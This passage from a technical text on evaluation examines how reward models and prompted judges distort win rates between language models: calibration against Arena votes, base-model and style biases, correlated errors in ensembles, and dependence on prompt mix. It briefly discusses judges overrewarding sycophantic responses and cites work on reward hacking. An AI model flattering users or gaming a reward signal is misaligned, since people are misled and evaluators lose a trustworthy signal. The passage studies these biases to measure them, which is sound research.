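Both corrections are specific to the prompts and generators that supplied the votes. In the example, the reward model overstates A's win rate by 9 points on average. If the prompts are half casual conversation, with an error of 18 points, and half programming questions, with no error, the correction is right only for an equal mixture. On a test of only programming questions, it would wrongly lower A's win rate by 9 points. Drawing the labelled prompts at random from the full test set, rather than choosing those easiest to judge, avoids this problem. Sood's version for mixed data lets the calibration curve depend on the topic or the length of the responses, but each extra distinction requires more votes to estimate.

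New generators pose a greater risk, because the error measured on one model may not hold for another. In Han and Kim's data, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated Google's models 12.6 points higher than voters did and Anthropic's 10.4 points lower. Using the Google error to correct an Anthropic model's win rate would subtract 12.6 points from a figure already 10.4 points too low, leaving it 23 points below the human figure. The error can differ even between versions of the same model, particularly if training has made its responses longer or changed their style. Fine-tuning the reward model on old votes can improve its correlation with voters on a new model, as Zhou and colleagues found, but measuring the average error still requires votes on that model.

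Platforms such as Arena create a further problem when they choose which models to compare based on the prompt or earlier votes. Suppose half of all prompts are about programming, and A wins 70% of human comparisons on those and 40% on the rest, so its win probability is 55%. If the platform compares A with B four times as often on programming prompts as on the rest, A wins 64% of the raw votes, and the standard correction does not remove that error. Sargent and colleagues solve this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the platform would choose that pair, which restores the 55%. The platform has to record those probabilities. It also has to keep choosing some pairs at random, because if it never shows a pair on some type of prompt, there are no votes of that type to weight.

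## Changing the reward model while the responses stay the same

Correcting a win rate requires human votes on the generators being compared. Researchers without such votes can still score the same prompts and responses with a second reward model. Any difference between the two win rates then comes from the reward models.

### One pair of generators under five reward models

In *CHARM*, Zhu and colleagues used five open reward models to score the AlpacaEval responses of 24 language models that also had Chatbot Arena Elo scores. Average reward rose with Elo under all five, but a few language models scored much higher than their Elo would suggest. The most extreme was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO (Gemma-SimPO for short), a version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 further trained on preference data with a method called SimPO. It ranked ninth of the 24 by Elo, but AlpacaEval's own prompted judge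 ranked it first, even after a correction for length.

Zhu and colleagues convert each pair of Elo scores into an expected win rate, $W_{\text{Elo}}$, and compare it with the soft win rate under the reward model, $\hat W$. They call the result the *mismatch degree*:

$$\text{MD}=\frac{|\hat W-W_{\text{Elo}}|}{\max(W_{\text{Elo}},\,1-W_{\text{Elo}})}.$$

The denominator is the largest error possible, so the mismatch degree runs from 0 to 1.

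Gemma-SimPO had an Elo score of 1216 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had 1272, so Gemma-SimPO should win about 42% of the time. *CHARM* gives only the mismatch degrees for this pair, so the win rates below come from solving the formula for $\hat W$.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Derived win rate of Gemma-SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 0.554 | 74% |
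| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM-llama3-8B-distill | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7b-0613 | 0.162 | 51% |
| Expected from Elo scores | 0 | 42% |

The derived figures assume that every reward model overrates Gemma-SimPO. The formula drops the sign of the error, so BTRM's figure could also be 33%.

Under Skywork's reward model, Gemma-SimPO leads by about 231 Elo points, whereas voters put it 56 Elo points behind. In win probability, that is an error of 37 percentage points, which chance cannot explain because the standard error with 805 prompts is below 2 percentage points. Skywork's model and BTRM differ by 28 percentage points, and the responses cannot explain this difference because both models scored the same ones.

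The scale of the rewards may explain some of the differences between the five reward models, since soft win rates move towards 50% when margins are small. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a soft win rate of 50% and a mismatch degree of 0.138, lower than any of the five. BTRM's low mismatch is therefore weak evidence that it judges this pair well. Hard win rates, which ignore the size of the margin, would have shown whether scale was responsible.

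Another weakness of the comparison with voters is that the Elo scores come from prompts that Arena visitors wrote, while the rewards come from AlpacaEval's questions. Zhu and colleagues justify this by AlpacaEval's 98% rank correlation with Arena, but a similar ranking does not guarantee a similar win rate for any one pair. If people like Gemma-SimPO better on AlpacaEval's questions than on Arena's, part of the mismatch comes from the prompts rather than from the reward models' error. Elo scores also change over time, and later scores for the same two models, 1278 and 1316, give an expected win rate of 45%.

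Zhu and colleagues chose this pair because it had the largest mismatch. Under the same Skywork reward model and against the same opponent, ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it had a mismatch of only 0.155. The Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had mismatches of 0.032 and 0.048, or errors of 2 to 3 percentage points. The extra preference training seems to cause the larger mismatch. When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 language models on AlpacaEval, the 60 with the highest average rewards included many small models with such training, which outscored much larger commercial ones. Many of the 228 have no Elo score, so human votes can't confirm that the reward models overrated all of these small models.

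Scorers that write out an assessment can differ just as much. Zhu and colleagues had six prompted judges and generative reward models compare Gemma-SimPO with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, on 1,000 prompts, with the responses in shuffled order.

| Scorer | Gemma-SimPO wins | DeepSeek-V3 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 662 | 338 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 499 | 500 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 432 | 563 |
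| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 365 | 570 |
| Qwen3-8B | 233 | 762 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 213 | 783 |

The published mismatch degrees imply that Gemma-SimPO should have won about 29% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B split its choices evenly, as random guessing would, so it may have failed to tell the responses apart rather than favoring Gemma-SimPO. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, came closest to 29%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that training in reasoning reduces the bias. However, both models gave Gemma-SimPO slightly too few wins, and DeepSeek-R1 was judging a model from its own developer.

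### Correcting a reward model with a score offset

*CHARM* also proposes a correction. It adds a constant $\Delta$ to every reward of the overrated generator and chooses $\Delta$ so that the soft win rate matches the Elo scores:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(m_i+\Delta)\approx W_{\text{Elo}}.$$

For example, three prompts with margins of +3, +1 and −1 give a soft win rate of 65%. An offset of −1.5 changes the margins to +1.5, −0.5 and −2.5 and lowers the soft win rate to 42%. The generator now loses the second prompt, which it had won narrowly. This offset works like the offset $\alpha$ in a calibration curve, with Elo scores in place of votes on the labelled prompts.

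Zhu and colleagues then built the correction into the reward model itself. They had Gemma-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 prompts, scored the answers, applied the offset, and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They trained the reward model on these labels for one pass through the data.

For Skywork's reward model, the mismatch degree fell from 0.639 to 0.03, which puts the win rate within 2 points of the expected 42%. The training labels already contained the target win rate for this pair, so two other results are stronger evidence that the correction works. The retrained reward model's win rates also moved closer to the Elo scores for Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral Large, which had supplied no training responses. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and varied writing styles, rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. Training on the same pairs without the offset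 left accuracy at 70.0%, so the gain came from the correction, not the additional data. BTRM, which had little mismatch to correct, got slightly worse.

Fine-tuning on real votes did badly here, although it seems more natural. After one pass through a public set of about 55,000 Arena votes, Skywork's reward model still had a mismatch of 0.459, or a win rate of about 69% for Gemma-SimPO. Its RM-Bench accuracy dropped to 60.4%, with the largest loss on safety questions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to public vote collections having too few comparisons with the overrated models, whereas Elo scores pool information from many opponents. The fine-tuning by Zhou, Song and Zanette worked better, but they measured correlation with votes on single comparisons. That correlation can improve while the reward model still overrates one generator.

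The offset doesn't help much with a new generator, which has no Elo score yet. For a generator that has one, the corrected win rate repeats information already in the votes. The mismatch also varied by type of prompt, and a single offset doesn't account for that.

### What a reward model takes from its base model

The language model on which a reward model is built, called its base model, affects which generators score well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models prefer responses from their own base model. The study collected eight language models' responses to 977 prompts and scored them with reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI developed from Llama.

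To avoid comparing raw rewards across reward models, they ranked the eight responses to each prompt and averaged the ranks. An average rank of $\bar k$, where 1 is best, corresponds to an average win rate of $(8-\bar k)/7$ against the other seven responses, so a shift of 0.35 in average rank changes the average win rate by 5 percentage points.

The eight language models differ in quality, so a high rank alone doesn't show favouritism. Malik and colleagues therefore tested whether, for example, Qwen-based reward models ranked Qwen's responses higher than other reward models did. They found a slight but statistically significant tendency to do this in all three families. The tendency remained when they separated reward models by training data, but the data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses from a Tulu model, favoured Tulu more than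 those trained on Skywork's data did.

A reward model's slight bias toward its own model family can still decide a close comparison between a Llama model and a Qwen model. Using a reward model from a third family avoids this bias, while using one from each of the two families at least reveals it. When researchers compare two versions of the same language model, the bias should benefit both about equally.

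The effect of the base model is easier to isolate in very short answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The rankings differed widely even between reward models with similar training, so they rejected the assumption that reward models are interchangeable. One developer had trained two of the reward models on the same preference data but from different base models. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

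*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) showed that this was part of a pattern. The study used psychologists' word lists and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The difference was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and was already present in the base models' word probabilities before any reward training.

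They then trained reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. Largely removing it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more, and even that did not close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and those based on the other two families. An existing pair of Gemma- and Llama-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

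These experiments used single-word answers, and the reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The experiments did not compare generators, so the effect on win rates is uncertain. The effect probably matters little for programming questions but could matter for advice about careers or family, where one generator may stress independence and another relationships.

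### How surface features become an advantage

A reward model can also favour a generator without any family connection, simply because it likes a feature of that generator's writing. Suppose A and B are otherwise evenly matched and A uses lists in a share $u_A$ of its responses, while B does so in a share $u_B$, independently of A. When only one response has a list, the reward model prefers it with probability $s$. Then

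$$W(A,B)=\frac12+\left(s-\frac12\right)(u_A-u_B).$$

If A uses lists 70% of the time, B uses them 20% of the time, and $s$ is 90%, A's win probability is 70%. The advantage disappears if both generators use lists equally often, no matter how much higher the reward model scores them.

That 70% may be right, because people may like lists too. If $s_h$ is the probability that people prefer the response with the list, the reward model's error is $(s-s_h)(u_A-u_B)$. Measuring this error requires people and reward models to compare responses that differ in just one feature.

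In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user (sycophancy), and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, keeps the side effects of rewriting from influencing the result. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided.

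Across the five features, four reward models and three prompted judges disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They strongly favoured lists, but not much more than people did, so the 70% in the example would be roughly correct.

On sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 41% of pairs, but they chose the sycophantic response about as often as people did, so most of those errors cancel in a win rate. The prompted judges chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If the share of responses that flatter users is 50 percentage points higher for A than for B, these judges would overstate A's win rate by about 15 points. On average over the five features, the reward models' preference rate differed from people's by 20.5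 points, so the same 50-point difference between A and B would produce an error of about 10 points.

All four reward models were trained on the same Skywork preference data, and Bharadwaj and colleagues looked there for the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response contained a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. These figures fit the idea that reward models pick up small regularities and exaggerate them, but the jargon figure is so close to an even split that this can hardly be the whole explanation.

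Adding training pairs in which the rejected response has the unwanted feature lowered the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and halved the average difference in preference rates, to 10 points. Accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench stayed about the same. Disagreement on lists and sycophancy rose slightly, because the reward models had not favoured either more than people did, so the new pairs overcorrected. Someone also has to name the feature first.

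The offset in *CHARM* needs no such list, and its effect suggests which features raised Gemma-SimPO's scores under Skywork's reward model. Before the correction, emojis appeared 357 times in the higher-scoring responses and 150 times in the lower-scoring ones. Afterwards the counts were 193 and 313, and the ratio for bold text also reversed. Since the offset can only turn Gemma-SimPO's wins into losses, these features must have been more common in its responses than in GPT-4o-mini's on the prompts where the winner changed. The ratio for length barely changed, which may be why AlpacaEval's judge still ranked Gemma-SimPO first after the correction for length.

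### Reporting and averaging several reward models

The simplest precaution is to report win rates from several reward models separately. If the win rates favor different language models, at least one reward model mispredicts what people prefer. Win rates that agree can still be wrong, as in the *CHARM* example, where all five derived win rates put Gemma-SimPO ahead of a model that voters preferred.

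Averaging the five figures gives 70%, still 28 points above the expected 42%. Treating the five reward models as independent measurements gives a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 83%, which excludes 42%. The spread between reward models is therefore not a valid error bar for the human win rate.

Averaging across reward models can reduce their individual noise, provided that researchers average the margins and not the win rates. In the earlier example, margins with a mean and standard deviation of 1 give a win probability of 84%, and noise with the same standard deviation lowers it to 76%. Four reward models with independent noise of this size would each give about 76%, so averaging their win rates would also give about 76%. Averaging their margins on each prompt before counting wins halves the standard deviation of the noise and raises the win probability to 81%. If the models' errors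 have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the margins raises it only to 78%.

The margins need a common scale before they are averaged, for example by dividing each reward model's margins by their standard deviation. Otherwise the reward model with the largest margins dominates the average. Prompt offsets cancel in the margins but affect other methods. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that taking the median or minimum of raw rewards is meaningless when each reward model has its own arbitrary offset for the prompt. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models with a shared base and the same training data gave substantially different scores to the same responses, but some of that variation may be differences in offset, which would not affect a win rate.

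Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging can and cannot remove. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error $c+u_j$ on a response, where $c$ is shared by all of them and $u_j$ is specific to one. The variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

More reward models shrink the second term but leave the first as it is. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two reward models, the average is only as precise as one from

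$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent reward models. However large $J$ becomes, this number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

More complex ways of combining evaluators' scores may improve little on the plain mean. Afrin and Shihab used five automatic evaluators to pick the best of 32 answers to mathematics questions and compared the mean with five alternatives, including one that gives less weight to evaluators with correlated errors. None of the alternatives picked reliably better answers. The test was small, and the generator solved only 3% of the questions, so useful differences could have gone unnoticed.

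### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose four reward models each have an 80% chance of identifying the generator that people prefer, and all four pick A. If their errors are independent and neither generator was the favourite beforehand, the odds that people prefer A are $4^4$ to 1, or 256 to 1. If the four always give the same answer because they learned the same biases from the same data, the odds are only 4 to 1, although the reported results would look identical in both cases.

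Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish a real difference in quality from an error that all the reward models share. If every reward model added the same bonus to responses with bold text, the scores would be the same as if bold text really made responses better by that amount and the reward models made no such error. Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they do not share, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence, such as human votes or answers that a program can check.

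Given such evidence, researchers can measure how much errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine prompted judges on a task with known labels. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected in the whole test. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured 21 judge configurations that label product data for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured ten open-weight judges. The table adds Afrin and Shihab's panel of four evaluators. The last column is $1/\rho$, the upper limit on $J_{\text{eff}}$ for any number of evaluators with the same error correlation. In the last two rows, $\rho$ is calculated from $J_{\text{eff}}$ by rearranging its formula.

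| Source | Evaluators | Error correlation | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Afrin and Shihab | 4 | 0.56 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Most of these figures are for prompted judges, and scalar reward models may differ. Afrin and Shihab's number may also be too low because they measured errors against another learned evaluator instead of people. They show that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

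Overlapping errors also distort significance tests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested whether judges prefer one set of responses to another, using samples of 100 response pairs. The result was significant in 79% of samples when every judge's vote counted as a separate observation, but in only 52% when each pair counted once. Averaging the verdicts on each prompt before testing gives the right sampling error, but it does not reveal a bias that all the evaluators share.

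### Choosing reward models that differ

Choosing evaluators from unrelated families reduces the overlap but does not remove it. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to at most 1.9 independent judges if they came from the same family, and 2.9 if they came from different families. Adding a second family therefore helps more than adding several more models from the first.

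The random seed used to train the base model affects a reward model more than the seed used in preference training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, then made five reward models from each by varying the seed of the preference training. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different base models disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 responses. Averaging five reward models with different bases also worked better than averaging five with the same base. Some errors remained after averaging, such as scoring formulaic answers too highly, because every reward model had learned them from the same preference data.

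The preference data should therefore differ as well, which is harder to arrange. The four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were two Gemma and two Llama models, but all were trained on the Skywork collection, which is itself a selection from existing datasets. Datasets with different names can also share a source of labels. GPT-4o, not people, labeled the Tulu data that Malik and colleagues used, so any reward model trained on that data may share GPT-4o's preferences with others trained on its labels. Some errors are common to nearly all reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues found that the ones they studied systematically gave low scores to mentions of certain identity groups, perhaps as a side effect of training against harmful content.

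Benchmark scores are a poor guide to choosing the reward models. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models on the pairs of responses where the models disagreed most, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which leads Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 results, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which had the lowest pairwise accuracy in PPE, came first with 91.6%. The percentages look extreme because the method selects pairs on which two reward models conflict, so when one is right the other is usually wrong. They do not measure accuracy on ordinary responses, and a different judge might have agreed with different reward models.

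The selection method is still useful when two reward models give different winners. Reading the 20 or 30 prompts on which their margins differ most often shows what one of them is rewarding, such as bold text or an evasive answer. Human votes on those prompts can show which reward model to distrust. But the votes can't correct the win rate, because these prompts are not a random sample.

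## Changing the prompts

Changing the prompts also changes the responses. The win rate may then change because one generator is really better at the new prompts, or because the reward model makes different errors on them. Using a second reward model can also change the win rate, but the responses stay the same.

### The overall result as a weighted average

Suppose the prompts fall into several kinds, such as code and casual chat. Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts of kind $k$ and $W_k(A,B)$ A's win probability on that kind. Since a win probability is an average over prompts,

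$$W(A,B)=\sum_k w_k\,W_k(A,B).$$

If A wins 70% of comparisons on code and 40% on chat, as in the earlier voting example, it wins 55% overall when the prompts are split equally between the two. If only a fifth of the prompts are code, A wins 46% and B is ahead. The models tie when a third of the prompts are code, and A leads when the share is higher. The overall soft win rate and mean margin are likewise averages of the per-category values, weighted by each category's share of the prompts.

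Researchers who publish a win rate for each kind of prompt therefore let readers compute the result for their own mix. That result is less precise if the test has few prompts of a kind the reader cares about. With 80 code prompts and 725 chat prompts, the equal-shares estimate in this example has a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.7 if the 805 prompts were split evenly. Reweighting also assumes that prompts of one kind are alike. A win rate on short programming exercises may not hold for debugging a large program, although both count as code.

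Nobody chooses the mix of prompts in a public collection. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted 135,634 votes that Chatbot Arena collected between April and July 2025, and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. With that share, A would get 49% in the example above and narrowly lose. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and voters still picked a winner on 79% of them. Another 205 were slight rewordings of "How many r's are in strawberry?"

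Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose the categories and set the weights themselves. This is sensible as long as users set the weights before they see the results. If generators A and B are equally good and are compared on 50 categories with 100 prompts each, A's win rate in its best category will average about 61%.

### How far rankings by human vote depend on the prompts

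The Arena votes involve no reward model, so they also show how much the real differences between language models vary with the prompt. Jung and colleagues ranked the 53 models separately in each of 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall one. The Spearman correlation was above 0.93 for the three closest categories, which included home maintenance and servers. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for web design code and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

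Rankings from a single category are based on fewer votes, so some of these differences are probably noise. Chance does not explain the result for the model minimax-m1, which ranked first on mathematics, with 138 wins and 30 losses, but only 19th overall. Its win rate on mathematics differed from its win rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors, far more than chance would produce even across all the combinations that Jung and colleagues examined.

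A handful of comparisons can determine which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small sets of votes whose removal changes the top model. They estimated how much each vote affects the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores.

| Comparisons | Who decided | Removed | Total |
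|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 | 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Prompted judge | 9 | 49,938 |
| MT-Bench | Prompted judge | 40 | 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 | 3,355 |

The two human votes on Chatbot Arena were enough to swap the ranks of two preview versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of the previews had lost to a model ranked below 40th. A result affects a Bradley–Terry fit in proportion to how far it departs from the predicted probability, so a loss to a far weaker opponent counts about twice as much as a loss to an equal. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators.

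This is a worst case, because the removed votes have to be chosen specifically to change the ranking, and it mostly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. A direct win rate is harder to overturn. With 443 wins and 362 losses on 805 prompts, erasing A's lead requires removing 81 of its wins, or 10% of the test.

### Separating real strength from reward-model error

Human votes on both kinds of prompt can show why a reward model's win rate changes between them. Suppose people vote on the same responses to code and chat prompts that the reward model scored, with these results for A:

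| | Code | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's win rate | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Human win rate | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Reward model's error | +10 points | −10 points | 20 points |

A really is better at code than at chat, but that accounts for only 10 of the 30 points. The other 20 come from the reward model, which overrates A on code and underrates it on chat. With equal shares of code and chat prompts, the two errors cancel in the average, so a check on the pooled votes would not have revealed them. If there are 100 votes on each kind of prompt and the reward model disagrees with 30% of them, the 20 points have a standard error of 7.6, so a few hundred votes are enough to detect an effect of this size but not a much smaller one.

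A program can often check answers to mathematics and programming prompts, and the two generators' pass rates then measure their relative strength directly. Votes are a weaker standard on such prompts. Jung and colleagues examined 2,143 mathematics comparisons in which two language models agreed on whether each answer was correct. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, so many of those votes must have been based on style.

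A reward model's lower accuracy on some kinds of prompts matters less than bias. In the synthetic benchmark by Zhou and Li, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the right response in 73% of chat pairs and 66% of reasoning pairs. If its errors were random, a true win probability of 70% would shrink to 59% on chat and 56% on reasoning, but the better generator would still lead.

Rewording a prompt can change how a reward model ranks the responses, even when the prompt's meaning and the responses stay the same. Zhou and Li paraphrased each prompt twice and rescored the same four responses with the reward models. The Skywork model gave the same ranking under all three wordings in only 58% of cases. This test is strict, because four responses can be ordered in 24 ways and a single swap counts as a failure. Still, paraphrasing a few hundred prompts and rescoring the existing responses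 is an easy way to check whether a narrow lead depends on phrasing.

### Agreement with voters on different subsets

Frick and colleagues repeated their comparison of reward models with Arena voters, using only subsets of the votes. The table gives the row-wise correlation, again multiplied by 100.

| Reward model | All votes | English | Similar responses | Mathematics | German | Shorter response won |
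|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 80.7 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 57.4 | 11.4 | 31.1 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 70.5 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 36.4 | 11.2 | −21.4 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 68.0 | 53.2 | 62.0 | 41.8 | 12.9 | −3.0 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 67.0 | 44.5 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 47.1 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 33.5 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| Baseline that prefers the longer response | 32.0 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 27.7 | 17.1 | −94.0 |

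The correlations are lower on German and mathematics prompts because the human win rates are noisier. The 568 German prompts give about three votes for each of the 190 pairs of language models, and the 2,564 mathematics prompts give about 13. If the true win rates in a row had a standard deviation of 15 points, even a scorer that reproduced them exactly would reach a correlation of only about 46 on German and 74 on mathematics, compared with 94 on all votes. Athene-RM-70B agreed with 67.7% of the German votes and 68.6% of the mathematics votes, slightly more than its 66.6% overall.

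Noise in the votes affects every reward model in a column, so differences between reward models are more informative. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had a correlation of 44.5 on English prompts and 67.3 on all other languages together, even though there were more English votes. From English to the other languages, Athene-RM-70B improved by only 4 points, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B got worse by 5. How well a reward model reproduces human win rates therefore depends on the combination of reward model and prompts, and a single overall figure doesn't show this.

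Unlike the other columns, the last one selects comparisons by their votes, keeping only those in which people chose the shorter response, so the length baseline's accuracy there is only 6%. Starling-RM-34B matched 39% of these votes. If the subset includes every vote of this kind, Starling's overall accuracy of 63% implies that it matched about 80% of the votes for longer responses. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched 63% of the votes for shorter responses and, by the same calculation, about 57% of the others. Starling's near-reversal of the human win rates thus reflects a strong bias toward longer responses, and it would probably score a terse generator too low on any set of prompts that call for brief answers.

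However, nobody can assemble such a subset in advance, because it depends on which model won. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) has the same problem. It used GPT-4o to infer the reasons behind 18,319 older Arena votes and fitted separate Elo scores for each reason. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for conciseness, where GPT-3.5 came first. A vote counts under conciseness only if conciseness helps to explain the win, so the subset includes a terse model's wins but leaves out its losses for omitting too much. The ranking therefore doesn't show which model people prefer when they ask for a short answer.

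The results by topic are more useful for choosing prompts. Accuracy and clarity explained many votes on computer science, while humour and engagement explained almost none. Humour and engagement mattered much more in the arts and humanities. A reward model that favours a lively tone could therefore be nearly right on arts and humanities prompts but badly wrong on computer science prompts.

### One pair of generators in six categories

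The mismatch between Gemma-SimPO's win rate under Skywork's reward model and its Elo scores also depends heavily on the prompts. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort their calibration prompts, which were not those of AlpacaEval, into six categories, then computed the mismatch degree against GPT-4o-mini in each. The win rates below again come from solving the formula, with an expected win rate of 42% in every category.

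| Category | Mismatch degree | Derived win rate of Gemma-SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | 0.322 | 61% |
| Instruction following | 0.411 | 66% |
| Creative writing | 0.538 | 73% |
| Code generation | 0.736 | 85% |
| Other | 0.875 | 93% |
| Factual questions | 0.894 | 94% |

The derivation assumes that the reward model overrates Gemma-SimPO. This must be true for the last three categories, because an equally large error in the other direction would put the win rate below zero. By the weighted-average identity, the same two generators and reward model would give Gemma-SimPO a win rate of 94% on a test of factual questions, 61% on a test of mathematics, and about 77% on an equal mixture.

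The range of 33 points could have either cause. Zhu and colleagues do not mention separate Elo scores for each category, and the same 42% is unlikely to be right for all six. If voters would give Gemma-SimPO only 30% on mathematics, the reward model's error there would be 31 points rather than 19, and mathematics would be a less safe category than it appears in the table. On factual questions, real strength could explain the result only if voters also preferred Gemma-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter model, more than nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe.

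The reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench was 0.9 points higher after retraining with a separate score offset for each category than with one offset for all prompts. This fits the idea that the bias varies by category, although the caveat about the Elo scores also applies to the offsets.

### Crossing reward models with prompt sets

Changing the reward model and the prompts one at a time can miss effects that appear only in certain combinations. A *crossed design* computes the win rate for every combination. Let $W_{jk}$ be A's win rate under reward model $j$ on prompt set $k$. It splits into

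$$W_{jk}=\mu+\alpha_j+\beta_k+\gamma_{jk},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the cells, $\alpha_j$ is the effect of the reward model, $\beta_k$ is the effect of the prompt set, and $\gamma_{jk}$ is their interaction, which is whatever the other terms leave over. Here is an invented example:

| | Prompt set 1 | Prompt set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Reward model 2 | 66% | 42% | 54% |
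| Average | 68% | 48.5% | 58.25% |

Each effect is the distance of a row or column average from the overall average of 58.25%. The prompt sets move the win rate by 9.75 points in either direction, and the reward models move it by 4.25. Adding both effects to the overall average gives 72.25% for the top left cell, but its win rate is 70%, so the interaction there is −2.25 points. The interaction has the same size in the other three cells, with alternating signs. The prompt sets account for 80% of the variation, measured by squared effects, the reward models for 15% and the interaction for 4%.

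The interaction is easier to read as a difference between differences. From prompt set 1 to prompt set 2, A's win probability falls 15 points under one reward model and 24 under the other. If each set has 805 prompts and the two reward models disagree on a quarter of them, this 9-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At least one of the reward models must then treat the generators differently on the two sets.

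A researcher who computed only the top left cell would report 70% with a 95% confidence interval from 66.8% to 73.2%. The other three cells all fall outside that interval, and A loses in one of them. The interval is correct for new prompts from the same source under the same reward model, but it doesn't account for the choice of source and reward model, which changes the result by up to 28 points.

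Both reward models are supposed to predict the same human votes, so if the rows of the table differ, at least one reward model is wrong. A difference between the columns, however, may be real. If set 1 is code and set 2 is chat, a developer of programming tools should use the first column and ignore the second, while someone who needs both can weight the columns by expected use. An average over the columns is not useful without a reason for the weights.

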